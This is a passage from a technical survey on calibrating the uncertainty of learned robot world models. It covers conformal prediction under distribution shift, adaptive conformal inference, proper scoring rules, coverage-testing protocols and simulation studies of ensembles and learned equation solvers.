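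The method generalises the rank argument. Suppose the engineer sees n + 1 data points without knowing which of them is the new one. If the points are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be new. Under covariate shift, let w(x) be the probability density of input x in the new conditions divided by its density in the calibration conditions. If point i is the new one, the joint density of all the points is the density of n + 1 calibration points multiplied by w(xᵢ). The probability that point i is the new one is therefore

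w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

The method assigns these probabilities to the scores and chooses the smallest threshold q such that the calibration scores up to q have total probability at least 1 − α. By the same reasoning as before, the new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. If the new point's own probability exceeds α, no finite threshold is large enough and the set is infinite.

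In the earlier track example, 10% of steps are on oil, and slip has a standard deviation of 3 cm on oil and 1 cm on dry track. The ordinary 95% interval was about ±2.5 cm. If half the steps in a new task are on oil, its coverage falls to about 79%. The correct weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for oily steps and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for dry ones. With plenty of data, they give an interval of ±4.9 cm and coverage of 95% in the new task. Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this formula, 1,000 weighted steps are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

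For a whole run under a new controller, the weight is a product. The cart's own dynamics are the same under both controllers and cancel, so the ratio at each step is the probability of the chosen command under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old controller chose between two commands with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first with probability 60%. The ratio is then 1.2 for the first command and 0.8 for the second. A 50-step run that uses only the first command has a weight of

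1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100.

Because the weights of calibration runs average 1, a finite 95% set for such a run would require about 173,000 calibration runs. Most runs under the new controller have far smaller weights because they mix the two commands. Even so, 1,000 calibration runs would have an effective sample size of only about 140 on average.

The problem is much worse if the new controller is deterministic. If it always gives the first command, calibration runs that happen to do the same have a weight of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and all others have a weight of zero. No realistic data set would contain even one run with a positive weight. Weighting also cannot help if the new controller takes the cart to places where the old one never went.

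Engineers often have to estimate the weights. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights is exactly valid for the conditions under which those weights would be correct, which differ slightly from the actual new conditions. In 2021, Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès used this to show that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, if the estimated weights, like the true weights, average 1. The weight for a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step, so errors in the ratios multiply. If the estimated ratio is 2% too high at each of 50 steps, the run's weight is about 2.7 times its correct value.

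The estimation problem is easier if the shift comes only from a change of controller and the engineer knows each controller's probabilities of choosing commands. Off-policy versions of conformal prediction use this knowledge. In 2023, for example, Daniele Foffano, Alessio Russo and Alexandre Proutiere developed a version for Markov decision processes that gives an interval for a new controller's total reward. Knowing both controllers makes the weights exact, but the weights still become extremely large as the horizon grows.

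### Gradual drift

An engineer who has no weights for the shift can still bound the loss of coverage by bounding the size of the shift. If the distribution of new runs is within a total variation distance d of the calibration distribution, coverage falls by at most d. Changes at each step add up, as they did for the Bayesian-network certificates, so a change of at most 0.2% per step lowers coverage by at most 10 percentage points over 50 steps.

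Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a more flexible bound in 2023. The engineer gives each calibration point a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and the new point has weight 1. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data set and its distribution after point i and the new point trade places. Coverage is then at least

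1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

These weights reflect how much the engineer trusts each point. They do not correct for a known shift, so the bound still contains a loss.

If the cart's wheels wear down slowly, for example, recent runs should get more weight. Suppose the runs are independent and the distance between the distributions of two runs grows by 0.01 percentage points with each run between them. Then dᵢ is at most twice this distance. With 1,000 equally weighted runs, the loss could reach 10 points. If each run has 1% less weight than the next, the limit drops to about 2 points, but the effective number of runs falls to about 200.

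This bound works poorly for a single long trajectory. Barber and Pananjady explain that when neighbouring steps are strongly dependent, moving the latest point to an earlier place can greatly change the joint distribution, so dᵢ can be large even if conditions never change. Their own proof avoids this problem by removing a block of neighbouring steps.

### Adjusting after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, requires no assumption about the shift. At each step, it builds a conformal set with an error rate αₜ, observes the outcome, and sets

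αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the error rate and widens the next set. A success raises the error rate slightly.

If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible outcome, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. αₜ therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the observed miss rate differs from α by exactly |αₜ₊₁ − α₁|/(γT), with t = T, and so by at most

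(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.01, T = 1,000 and αₜ starting at 0.1, the bound is 0.91/10, or about 9 percentage points. It is this wide mainly because it allows for coverage above the target. Coverage can fall below the target by much less: αₜ can fall only from 0.1 to −0.01, so with a 90% target the observed coverage is at least 88.9%. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary designs.

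The bound does not guarantee coverage at any particular step, however. A rule could again meet the target without using the data, by returning the empty set at every tenth step and the set of all outcomes at the other nine. Adaptive conformal inference can behave almost the same way. Suppose the cart's errors keep growing, so that every finite set misses. After enough misses, αₜ drops below 0 and the sets become infinite. Each success then raises αₜ by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009, so the method settles into about nine infinite sets for every miss, which gives 90% long-run coverage even though no finite set contains the truth.

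If conditions change abruptly while αₜ is 0.1, the method may also miss 12 times in a row before it returns an infinite set. A verifier cannot rely on these sets to prove that the cart will stop in time, because the cart may need to stop during those misses.

The engineer learns whether a 50-step prediction was right only 50 steps after making it, and has to issue 49 more in the meantime. With this delay, up to 61 predictions in a row could miss in the same example. The argument for the long-run bound still works, but αₜ can fall further below zero while the results of old predictions are still arriving, so the possible shortfall in coverage over 1,000 predictions grows from 1.1 to about 5.5 percentage points.

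In 2023, Anushri Dixit, Lars Lindemann and colleagues applied adaptive conformal inference to robot motion planning. They ran a separate copy for each number of steps ahead and updated each copy when its outcome arrived. This gives long-run average coverage at each horizon. Zhou and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal inference lacks a finite-sample guarantee for all steps of a trajectory together. Their own method has one, but only for exchangeable trajectories, not for arbitrary shifts.

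### The price of a strict long-run target

A larger step size γ tightens the long-run bound and reacts faster to change, but it makes the size of the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès later developed a version that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. Another variant, conformal PID control, uses ideas from control engineering and can also use a forecast of future errors.

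Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of the instability is unavoidable. They analyse a form of the method that adjusts the threshold q directly instead of the error rate. With a constant step size, q moves after every observation, so the probability of coverage at the next step keeps fluctuating even if the data are independent and conditions never change. Steps that shrink over time can make q settle at the correct value, but they weaken the long-run guarantee.

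Correct sets miss at random. Over 10,000 independent steps, a set with exactly 90% coverage misses about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that must keep the number of misses between 990 and 1,010 on every sequence will therefore often have to use the wrong set.

Gui and colleagues require the observed coverage to stay within a constant times T^(−b) of the target, for every T and every sequence. (They call the exponent β, which is unrelated to mixing.) If b is at most 1/2, some methods can meet this requirement and still match the rate at which split conformal prediction approaches correct coverage on independent data. For larger b, the total disagreement with an ideal set over T steps must grow at least as fast as T^b. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size corresponds to b = 1, so its average disagreement per step never goes to zero.

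Their best method uses the ordinary conformal set and overrides it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range. On an arbitrary sequence, only the set of all outcomes is certain to contain the next one. A method can therefore strictly guarantee long-run coverage without assumptions only if it is allowed to return a useless set.

### Shifts that a planner causes

A planner uses the world model to search for actions with good predicted results, so it favours actions whose results the model overestimates as well as actions that really are good. Suppose there are 100 routes past an obstacle, all with a true clearance of 10 cm, and the model predicts too much clearance for some and too little for others. An engineer calibrates on randomly chosen routes and subtracts a safety margin large enough for 95 of the 100. If the planner picks the route with the largest predicted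 clearance, it picks the one with the largest overestimate, because the true clearances are equal. The margin does not cover that route, so coverage is zero for the planner's choice even though it is 95% for a random route.

The effect is smaller if the true clearances vary more than the model's errors, because the planner then chooses mostly on real differences. Searching more widely makes the effect larger, because more candidates give the planner more chances to find a large error.

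If the planner uses only the trained model, and not the calibration data, this is ordinary covariate shift with known weights. A planner that always picks the top route has a weight of 100 for that route and zero for the rest. A finite 95% set needs 19 runs on the chosen route, which takes about 1,900 random calibration runs. If the planner instead chooses at random among good routes, with a probability of at most 5% for each, the maximum weight is 5 and 95 runs are enough. Randomising somewhat lowers the predicted quality of the planner's choices, but it allows a guarantee for them.

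If the planner also learns from the calibration data, the new input depends on the same data that determine the size of the set, so the weights for covariate shift are no longer correct. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues named this feedback covariate shift in 2022. They studied protein design, where a model learns from measured proteins and an algorithm then uses that model to propose new ones that should score well.

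Their solution, like the weighted method, considers how likely each of the n + 1 data points is to be the new one. For each point i, they calculate how likely the algorithm would have been to propose it after learning from the other n points. They divide this by the probability of point i in the original data to get its weight. With these weights, the coverage guarantee is exact at any sample size. The engineer must know the algorithm's selection probabilities and, in general, retrain the model for every point and every possible outcome. This much retraining is practical for some simple models, such as linear regression, but takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

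A robot that keeps learning repeats this loop many times, and each new action depends on all the data before it. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues extended the theory to this case by showing that, in principle, a conformal guarantee exists for any joint distribution of the data. The exact weight of a point is the total probability of all the orders in which that point comes last, divided by the total probability of all orders. With 19 calibration points and one test point, there are 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so Prinster and colleagues also derived approximations that account for only the most recent rounds of feedback.

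Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require these calculations, because its bound on the long-run miss rate holds for any sequence the planner produces. However, all the misses could fall on the most dangerous decisions without violating the bound.

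## How multi-step forecasts are scored and coverage is tested

Most guarantees for dependent or shifting data rely on quantities that engineers cannot check, such as how quickly the dependence between observations fades. Engineers therefore also test world models on new runs. They score the predictions, compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and count how often the uncertainty sets contain the true outcome.

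### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(F, y) to a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. Like the negative log-likelihood, a proper rule gives the true distribution G the lowest average penalty:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F,

where Y is a draw from G. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher average penalty. The standard reference is Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which appeared in a journal in 2007. They treat scores as rewards, but most later work reverses the sign so that lower is better. With that sign, four of their scores are:

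- the logarithmic score, −log p(y), where p is the forecast density;
- the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast;
- the energy score, E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖, which extends the CRPS to vectors, such as all 50 positions in a rollout;
- the interval score, (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval), for an interval from l to u with a target coverage of 1 − α.

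The CRPS also equals ∫(F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz, where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most z. The second term of the CRPS, half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, offsets the penalty for spread that reflects real uncertainty. Without it, a forecaster would get the best average score by putting all the probability on the median.

Suppose the forecast for the cart's next advance is normal with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 1 cm. If the cart advances exactly 10 cm, the logarithmic score is 0.9 and the CRPS is 0.23 cm. If it advances 20 cm, the logarithmic score is 50.9 and the CRPS is 9.4 cm. For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only linearly, so one extreme miss can dominate the average logarithmic score. The CRPS of a forecast without spread equals the absolute error, so an engineer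 can use it to compare an ensemble with a single network. Engineers can also train a model by minimising a proper score, such as the logarithmic score used to train deep ensembles.

An improper score can favour a worse forecast. One example is the linear score, which rewards a forecast in proportion to its density p(y) at the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, made 48 hours ahead by a five-member weather ensemble. They centred a normal distribution on the ensemble's mean and set its standard deviation to the ensemble's multiplied by a factor r. The ensemble was overconfident, and four proper scores were best at values of r between 1.62 (the CRPS) and 2.41 (the logarithmic score). The linear score was best at r = 0.05, which cuts a standard deviation that was already too small to a twentieth of its size. For this reason, Pinson and Tastu warn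 in *Discussion of Prediction intervals* that comparisons based on improper scores can never be trusted.

### Narrow misses and wide hits

For a 95% interval, α = 0.05, so each centimetre by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as 40 cm of width. Suppose one model predicts that the cart will advance between 9 and 11 cm, another predicts between 6 and 14 cm, and the cart advances 11.2 cm. The narrow interval misses by 0.2 cm and scores 2 + 40 × 0.2 = 10. The wide interval contains the outcome and scores 8, which is better. If the cart had advanced 11.1 cm, the narrow interval would still have missed, but its score of 6 would have been better than the wide interval's 8.

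When slip is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the narrow interval has an average score of 8.7 over many steps and the wide one 8.0. The correct interval, ±1.96 cm, has an average score of 4.7.

Gneiting and Raftery show why coverage and average width are not enough to compare sets. They simulated a process whose next value is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that depends on the current value, and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 predictions:

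| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interval for the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Interval with the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals have the right coverage, but they are that narrow because they shrink to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. A verifier using them would have almost no protection in those states.

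A good interval score does not guarantee enough coverage. For the cart, the ±1.8 cm interval has an average score of 4.74, slightly better than the 4.79 for ±2.2 cm. But the narrower interval covers only 92.8% of steps, while the wider one covers 97.2%. If verification requires 95% coverage, only the wider interval is suitable.

### Dependence between steps

A common way to score a rollout is to average the CRPS over its steps, but Ziel and Berk (2019) point out in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that the distributions at individual steps do not determine the joint distribution of all H steps. A model that predicts the correct distribution for the cart's position at each step gets the best possible expected CRPS, even if it wrongly treats the errors at different steps as independent. The true errors at steps 49 and 50 have a correlation of 0.99 because they share 49 slips. Sets with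 99.5% coverage at each step contain the cart's whole path about 95% of the time, but under the model's independence assumption this probability would be 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%.

The energy score is strictly proper, so with unlimited data a forecast with the wrong correlation would score worse than the correct forecast, but the difference can be small. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, studied forecasts of two normally distributed variables. If the variables are perfectly correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent, the expected score is only about 7% worse. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast uses 0.4, the expected score is less than 2% worse.

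Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced the variogram score in 2015 to detect such errors. It compares the differences between steps:

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The weights wᵢⱼ let the engineer emphasise some pairs of steps. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) suggests giving less weight to pairs that are far apart, because their correlation is usually weaker and adds mostly noise. For the cart's errors at steps 49 and 50, the true average difference is 0.8 cm, but the model with independent errors predicts 7.9 cm. With p = 1, that model's expected variogram score for this pair is about 140 times that of the correct forecast.

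However, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* that the variogram score cannot detect a constant bias. If the model places the cart 30 cm too far from the wall at every step, the differences between steps stay the same, and so does the score.

Researchers disagree about how much the energy score's weakness matters. Ziel and Berk argue that the size of a change in score is not very informative by itself. They use the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference between two forecasts' scores with the sampling error of that difference. By this standard, the energy score detected wrong dependence comparably well in their simulations. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) compared four scores on financial data and found that the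 energy score generally discriminated less well than the others, while the variogram score with p = 0.5 did best in most settings. These findings are compatible. With enough test runs, a 2% difference in energy score can reliably rank two models, but someone who sees only one model's score can't tell from it that the correlations are wrong. Reporting the variogram score alongside the energy score takes little extra work.

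### Comparing stated probabilities with frequencies

A proper score combines calibration and sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. In 2007, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Several checks measure calibration alone.

The probability integral transform (PIT), u = F(y), is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than the observed value y. If the forecasts are correct and continuous, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its histogram should be flat. A rank histogram is the equivalent for an ensemble. With M members, the observation should be equally likely to take each of the M + 1 ranks. According to Pic and colleagues, a U-shaped histogram suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump suggests that they are too wide, and a slope suggests that they are biased.

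A histogram can be flat even when the forecasts are poor in some states. On the partly oily track, for example, a model that ignores the surface could predict the overall distribution of slip at every step. Its histogram would be flat, but a separate histogram for the oily steps would be U-shaped. A histogram of single-step values also doesn't show dependence across time.

The spread–error ratio is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble's mean divided by the root of the average variance between members. In Gneiting and Raftery's weather data it was 3.30/2.13, or 1.55. A perfect ensemble of five would have a ratio of √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.10 if the variance is calculated with a divisor of M − 1 for M members. This is above 1 because the mean of five members is slightly random. The ratio is an average over all states, so an ensemble that is too wide on dry track and too narrow on oil can still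 get a perfect value. It also does not depend on whether the largest errors occur when the ensemble is widest.

Expected calibration error applies to stated probabilities of an event, such as a collision. The engineer sorts n forecasts into bins by stated probability and calculates

Σ (n_b/n) |f_b − p_b|,

where bin b contains n_b forecasts with an average stated probability of p_b, and the event occurred in a fraction f_b of them. If 2% of runs end in a collision, a model that says 2% before every run has an error near zero, but it cannot distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. Small bins cause the opposite problem. With 50 forecasts in a bin and a correct probability of 10%, f_b typically differs from p_b by about 3 percentage points through chance alone.

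For uncertainty sets, the most direct check is to count how often they contain the truth, and the result depends on what the engineer counts:

- Coverage per step is the fraction of test runs covered at that step. It ignores dependence between steps.
- Coverage per trajectory is the fraction of runs covered at every step. It treats a run that leaves one set by a millimetre in the same way as one that hits the wall.
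- Coverage per region is a separate count for each part of the state space, such as dry and oily track. It can find weak regions that the average hides, but only if someone thought to define them.

Misses can also concentrate in particular machines. Suppose 5% of carts have a worn wheel, and the sets miss these carts at every step but always cover the others. Coverage at each step is then 95% across all carts but zero for the worn ones. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) distinguishes these two kinds of coverage, across series and along a single series, and notes that no method can guarantee coverage along a single series without assumptions about the distribution.

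### How many test runs are enough

Suppose the cart stays inside its sets in all of 35 independent test runs. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁵. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%.

Thirty-five runs without a miss are therefore compatible with coverage of only 91.8%. The engineer needs 59 runs without a miss to bring the limit on the miss rate down to 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

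Calibrated sets will usually fail a test that requires 59 runs without a miss, because they are supposed to miss sometimes. Sets with exactly 95% coverage pass only about 5% of the time, and sets with 99% coverage pass only 55% of the time. A longer test can allow some misses. For example, 181 runs with at most four misses also establish at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

It takes many more runs to tell 99% coverage from 98%. Over n independent runs, the expected number of misses is 0.01n in one case and 0.02n in the other, with standard deviations of about √(0.0099n) and √(0.0196n). To limit the risk of either mistake to 5%, the two expected numbers must be at least 1.645 times the sum of these standard deviations apart. This gives

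n ≈ (1.645 × (0.0995 + 0.14)/0.01)² ≈ 1,550.

The engineer would expect about 16 misses at 99% coverage and 31 at 98%, and would treat 23 or more as evidence that coverage is below 99%. By the same calculation, testing whether one model has better coverage than another would take about 3,200 runs per model if each is tested on separate runs.

These numbers are counts of whole trajectories, not single steps, and they apply to each region separately. If 10% of runs start on oil, the engineer needs about 590 runs to get 59 that start there. If the engineer runs independent tests on 20 regions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

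### When misses cluster in time

Often an engineer has only one long run, calibrates on its first n one-step errors and tests on the next m. If the errors are independent, the observed coverage has a standard error of about

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)).

The 1/n term reflects randomness in the calibration set, and the 1/m term reflects randomness in the test set. For a 90% target and 1,000 points in each set, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points.

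Zhai and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for dependent errors. It replaces α(1 − α) with the covariance between coverage at one step and coverage at another, summed over all time lags in both directions, including zero. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring steps and is multiplied by 0.6 with each further step. The sum is then four times α(1 − α), and the standard error doubles to 2.7 points. Under independence, an observed coverage of 87% would be 2.2 standard errors below the target, which many engineers would take as proof of miscalibration. With the correct formula, it is only 1.1 standard errors below and could easily be chance.

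The engineer can estimate the sum by dividing the calibration data into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them. Zhai and colleagues tested this on two simulated processes that alternate between calm and turbulent periods. With about 524,000 points each for calibration and testing, a test that ignored dependence had false-alarm rates of 16% and 32% on the two processes, instead of the stated 5%. The block method reduced these rates to 5.5% and 5.6%. With 512 points each for calibration and testing, the block method's rates were 10.5% and 12.9%, but a correction for the small number of blocks reduced them to 4.8% and 6.2%.

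Dependence can also fade so slowly that the sum of covariances is infinite. In the most extreme process that Zhai and colleagues simulated, even with a million test points, observed coverage fell between 84.3% and 94.0% in 95% of cases, for a target of 90%. They developed a separate block method for such data, which repeats calibration and testing on shorter stretches of the calibration data. On hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, observed coverage was about 91.2% for a 90% target. A test that assumed exchangeability rejected the hypothesis that coverage was correct, but the block method did not.

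All these results assume a stationary process and a model trained on independent data. A large deviation from the target therefore does not show whether the sets are miscalibrated or conditions changed between calibration and testing.

### A protocol for a fair test

An engineer who wants to know whether a world model's sets are good enough for a verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the horizon, the target coverage, the controller and the distribution of starting states before the test. Use runs that played no part in training, calibration or the choice between methods.
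2. Make whole trajectories the unit of the test. Count a run as covered only if the sets at all H steps contain the true states, and report the number of runs along with a confidence interval for coverage.
3. Report the size of the sets at several steps beside the coverage, in physical units where possible. If some sets are infinite or empty, say how many, since an average size can hide both.
4. Name the regions that matter in advance, and collect enough runs in each to support a separate result.
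5. Describe each distribution shift in terms that someone else could reproduce, such as "half of all steps on oil instead of 10%", and choose it before seeing any results. Report every shift tested, including those where coverage collapsed. If a planner will use the model, one of the tests should consist of runs that the planner itself selected.

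## Simulation studies of ensembles and Bayesian networks

A simulator provides most of what a fair test needs because an engineer can start it in any state, read off the true next state, and repeat a run thousands of times. The engineer can also easily change one condition, such as the friction of the track, and measure how coverage responds. However, a simulator can't reveal effects that its programmers left out, and engineers can simulate only the shifts they anticipate. Many standard simulated robot tasks are also deterministic, so they don't test whether a model estimates random variation correctly.

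### Early results on reward

Bayesian neural networks were first used in this field to replace Gaussian processes. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, uses a Gaussian process as its world model and learns to control a machine from very few trials. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) explains that PILCO replaces the distribution it predicts at each step with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance, then uses that as the input for the next step. In 2016, Yarin Gal, Rowan McAllister and Carl Rasmussen replaced the Gaussian process with a dropout network. Chua and colleagues report that this version learned cart-pole, a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, in 2,000 time steps.

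PETS, an algorithm that Chua and colleagues built on deep ensembles, was as data-efficient as this on cart-pole and also worked on harder tasks. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard algorithms that learn without a world model. The ensembles were meant to prevent overfitting while data were scarce, so that the networks could learn quickly, as Gaussian processes do.

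Gaussian processes may still give better uncertainty estimates than deep ensembles. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that deep ensembles rarely match the coverage of Gaussian processes away from the training data, although its comparison is a small one-dimensional example. Using more than ten ensemble members brought no appreciable improvement in its experiments.

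The main results for PETS concern reward, which is weak evidence about coverage. PETS carries out only the first action of each plan, measures the new state, and plans again. It may therefore still achieve a high reward when its model's uncertainty sets are far too narrow at step 30. A verifier, however, needs the sets for step 30 to be correct before the run begins.

### Coverage over a hundred steps

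Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how coverage changes along a rollout. Singh tested a version of the Robotic World Model with an ensemble of five, which predicts 45 state variables of a four-legged robot. The data were ten 20-second recordings at 50 steps per second, apparently from the simulator Isaac Lab. Singh divided these recordings into 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps.

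If errors are normal and the stated standard deviation is correct, 68% of true values lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. When the disagreement between ensemble members was used as the standard deviation in the published model, 16% of true values fell within this range at the first step and 4.6% over the first 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 for one step, by 31 for 100 steps and by 42 for 368 steps.

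Much of this growth occurs because the published code averages the five predictions at each step and gives every member that average as its next input. In the earlier cart example, the five members predict advances of 9.8 to 10.2 cm per step, with an average of 10 cm. If the true average advance is 10.1 cm, the average prediction is 5 cm short after 50 steps. But the members all started the last step from the same position, so their predictions still have a standard deviation of only 0.14 cm. If each member had continued from its own predictions, the standard deviation would be 7.1 cm, which is large enough to account for the error. When Singh ran the robot's ensemble this way, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

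That is still less than half the target, and the disagreement was too small even at the first step, before any errors could accumulate. One reason is that the five members share a large common network, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to those of the others. If the common network discards some information about the robot's state, no member can use it, and they may all make the same mistake.

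Singh also trained ensembles of completely separate networks. On data that the models had not seen, and with each member continuing from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps was as follows:

| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Coverage (target 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five members with a common network | 4 | 46% |
| Five separate members | 4 | 60% |
| Five members with a common network | 20 | 42% |
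| Three separate members | 20 | 48% |

Training the members separately helps, but they still share errors that come from having the same data and architecture. The comparison is also somewhat confounded, because the separate networks have more parameters in total.

Each ensemble member also predicts a variance, which should represent random variation, but in this model it was close to zero. The code draws a sample from the predicted normal distribution and minimises its squared distance from the true value y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the system is. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small with this loss and almost exactly right with the usual negative log-likelihood. The near-zero variance is therefore a fault of this implementation,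 not of ensembles in general.

Singh could not establish whether the published model was trained on the ten recordings. If it was, its coverage on new data could be even lower. For Singh's own models, the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps was about a third lower on training data than on new data. The study covers one robot with one gait and introduces no deliberate distribution shift. The model's designers use the disagreement as a penalty in planning and never claimed that it gives calibrated intervals.

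### Accurate steps and inaccurate rollouts

A model that predicts one step ahead accurately can still predict poorly over many steps. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) compares different losses for training the same network, which has a probability distribution only over the weights of its last layer. The comparison uses 18 simulated systems, most of them chaotic, and recordings from a real balancing robot.

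On the robot data, a network trained with the usual one-step likelihood had a median squared error of 0.005 after one step, compared with 0.010 for a network trained on its own 40-step rollouts. After 100 steps, the one-step network's median error was 0.37, about 18 times the rollout-trained network's 0.021. Training on single steps does not expose a network to the slightly wrong states that its own predictions will produce.

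Training with the one-step likelihood can also make predictions too uncertain. One of the simulated systems moves around a loop, slowly in some places and quickly in others. About 82% of the training data come from the slow parts, so the network learns the fast parts less well. The model has a single noise variance for all states, and maximising the likelihood sets it to the mean squared error, so the large errors in the fast parts inflate the estimated noise everywhere. Networks trained with the CRPS, which penalises large errors less heavily, estimated the noise almost correctly.

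Better predictions did not always bring better coverage. On several systems, the network trained on its own rollouts with the CRPS had lower coverage than one trained with an older multi-step method, even though the older method sometimes produced rollouts that diverged. Brunzema and colleagues found that coverage could improve if training kept the weight distribution closer to its prior, and they recommend using held-out data to choose how strongly to do this. They did not compare their networks with ensembles or Gaussian processes.

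### Learned equation solvers under a shift

Some of the clearest tests of distribution shift use networks that imitate solvers of differential equations. These networks predict how a whole field, such as the velocity of a fluid, changes over time. A conventional solver provides the true answer, so researchers can produce as much test data as they want.

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, tested several methods on three sets of equations: waves, fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) and electrically conducting fluids (magnetohydrodynamics). The networks trained on initial conditions from one range of parameters, and the tests used both that range and a different one. For waves, each rollout had 20 steps. The table gives the share of true values inside intervals with a target of about 95%, first for familiar conditions and then for the new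 ones:

| Method | Waves | Fluid flow | Conducting fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 97% → 90% | 82% → 44% | 41% → 17% |
| Deep ensemble | 98% → 83% | 91% → 31% | 78% → 40% |
| Bayesian neural network | 97% → 92% | 90% → 85% | 90% → 62% |
| Conformal prediction | 96% → 96% | 96% → 96% | 96% → 96% |

For fluid flow, a single ordinary network's error was 35 times as large under the new conditions, and the disagreement among the ensemble's members did not grow nearly enough to match. If the errors were normally distributed, 31% coverage would mean that the stated standard deviation was about five times too small. All the members had learned from the same range of conditions, so they could extrapolate in similar ways and make similar errors. But the size of the error alone does not predict the loss of coverage. For waves, the single network's error grew about 140-fold, yet the ensemble's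 coverage was still 83%.

The Bayesian network seems to have handled the new fluid-flow conditions best, as its error barely changed. But its error was already about 65 times that of the single network under familiar conditions, so its intervals had to be wide even there.

Gopakumar and colleagues say they validated their conformal sets on the same range of conditions that they used for calibration. This suggests that the sets for the new conditions had calibration data from those conditions, whereas the other methods had none. If so, the test confirms the theorem for exchangeable data but gives no evidence about a shift that an engineer has not foreseen. The paper's own conformal method also had about 95% coverage in both ranges, without true solutions, but it covers the amount by which a prediction violates the equation. A verifier would still need to show that a small violation at every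 step implies a small error in the state.

In *Conformal Prediction on Quantifying Uncertainty of Dynamic Systems*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work often tested only one-step predictions. They cite as an example a 2024 study by S. Chandra Mouli and colleagues of learned solvers outside their training domain. Their own test predicts ten steps of fluid flow. For one type of network, an ensemble of six had an average stated standard deviation of 0.089 but a root-mean-square error of 0.37. Dropout gave similar results, with 0.11 and 0.38. The conformal intervals corresponded to a standard deviation of 0.41 for an error of 0.33, so they were somewhat too wide. This may be because the threshold, as the paper describes it, was the largest calibration error rather than the 95% quantile.

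They then rotated the fluid by 90 degrees in both the calibration and the test data. The errors stayed the same, but the conformal intervals became more than twice as wide. A single calibration score is therefore weak evidence of how useful the intervals will be in another setting.

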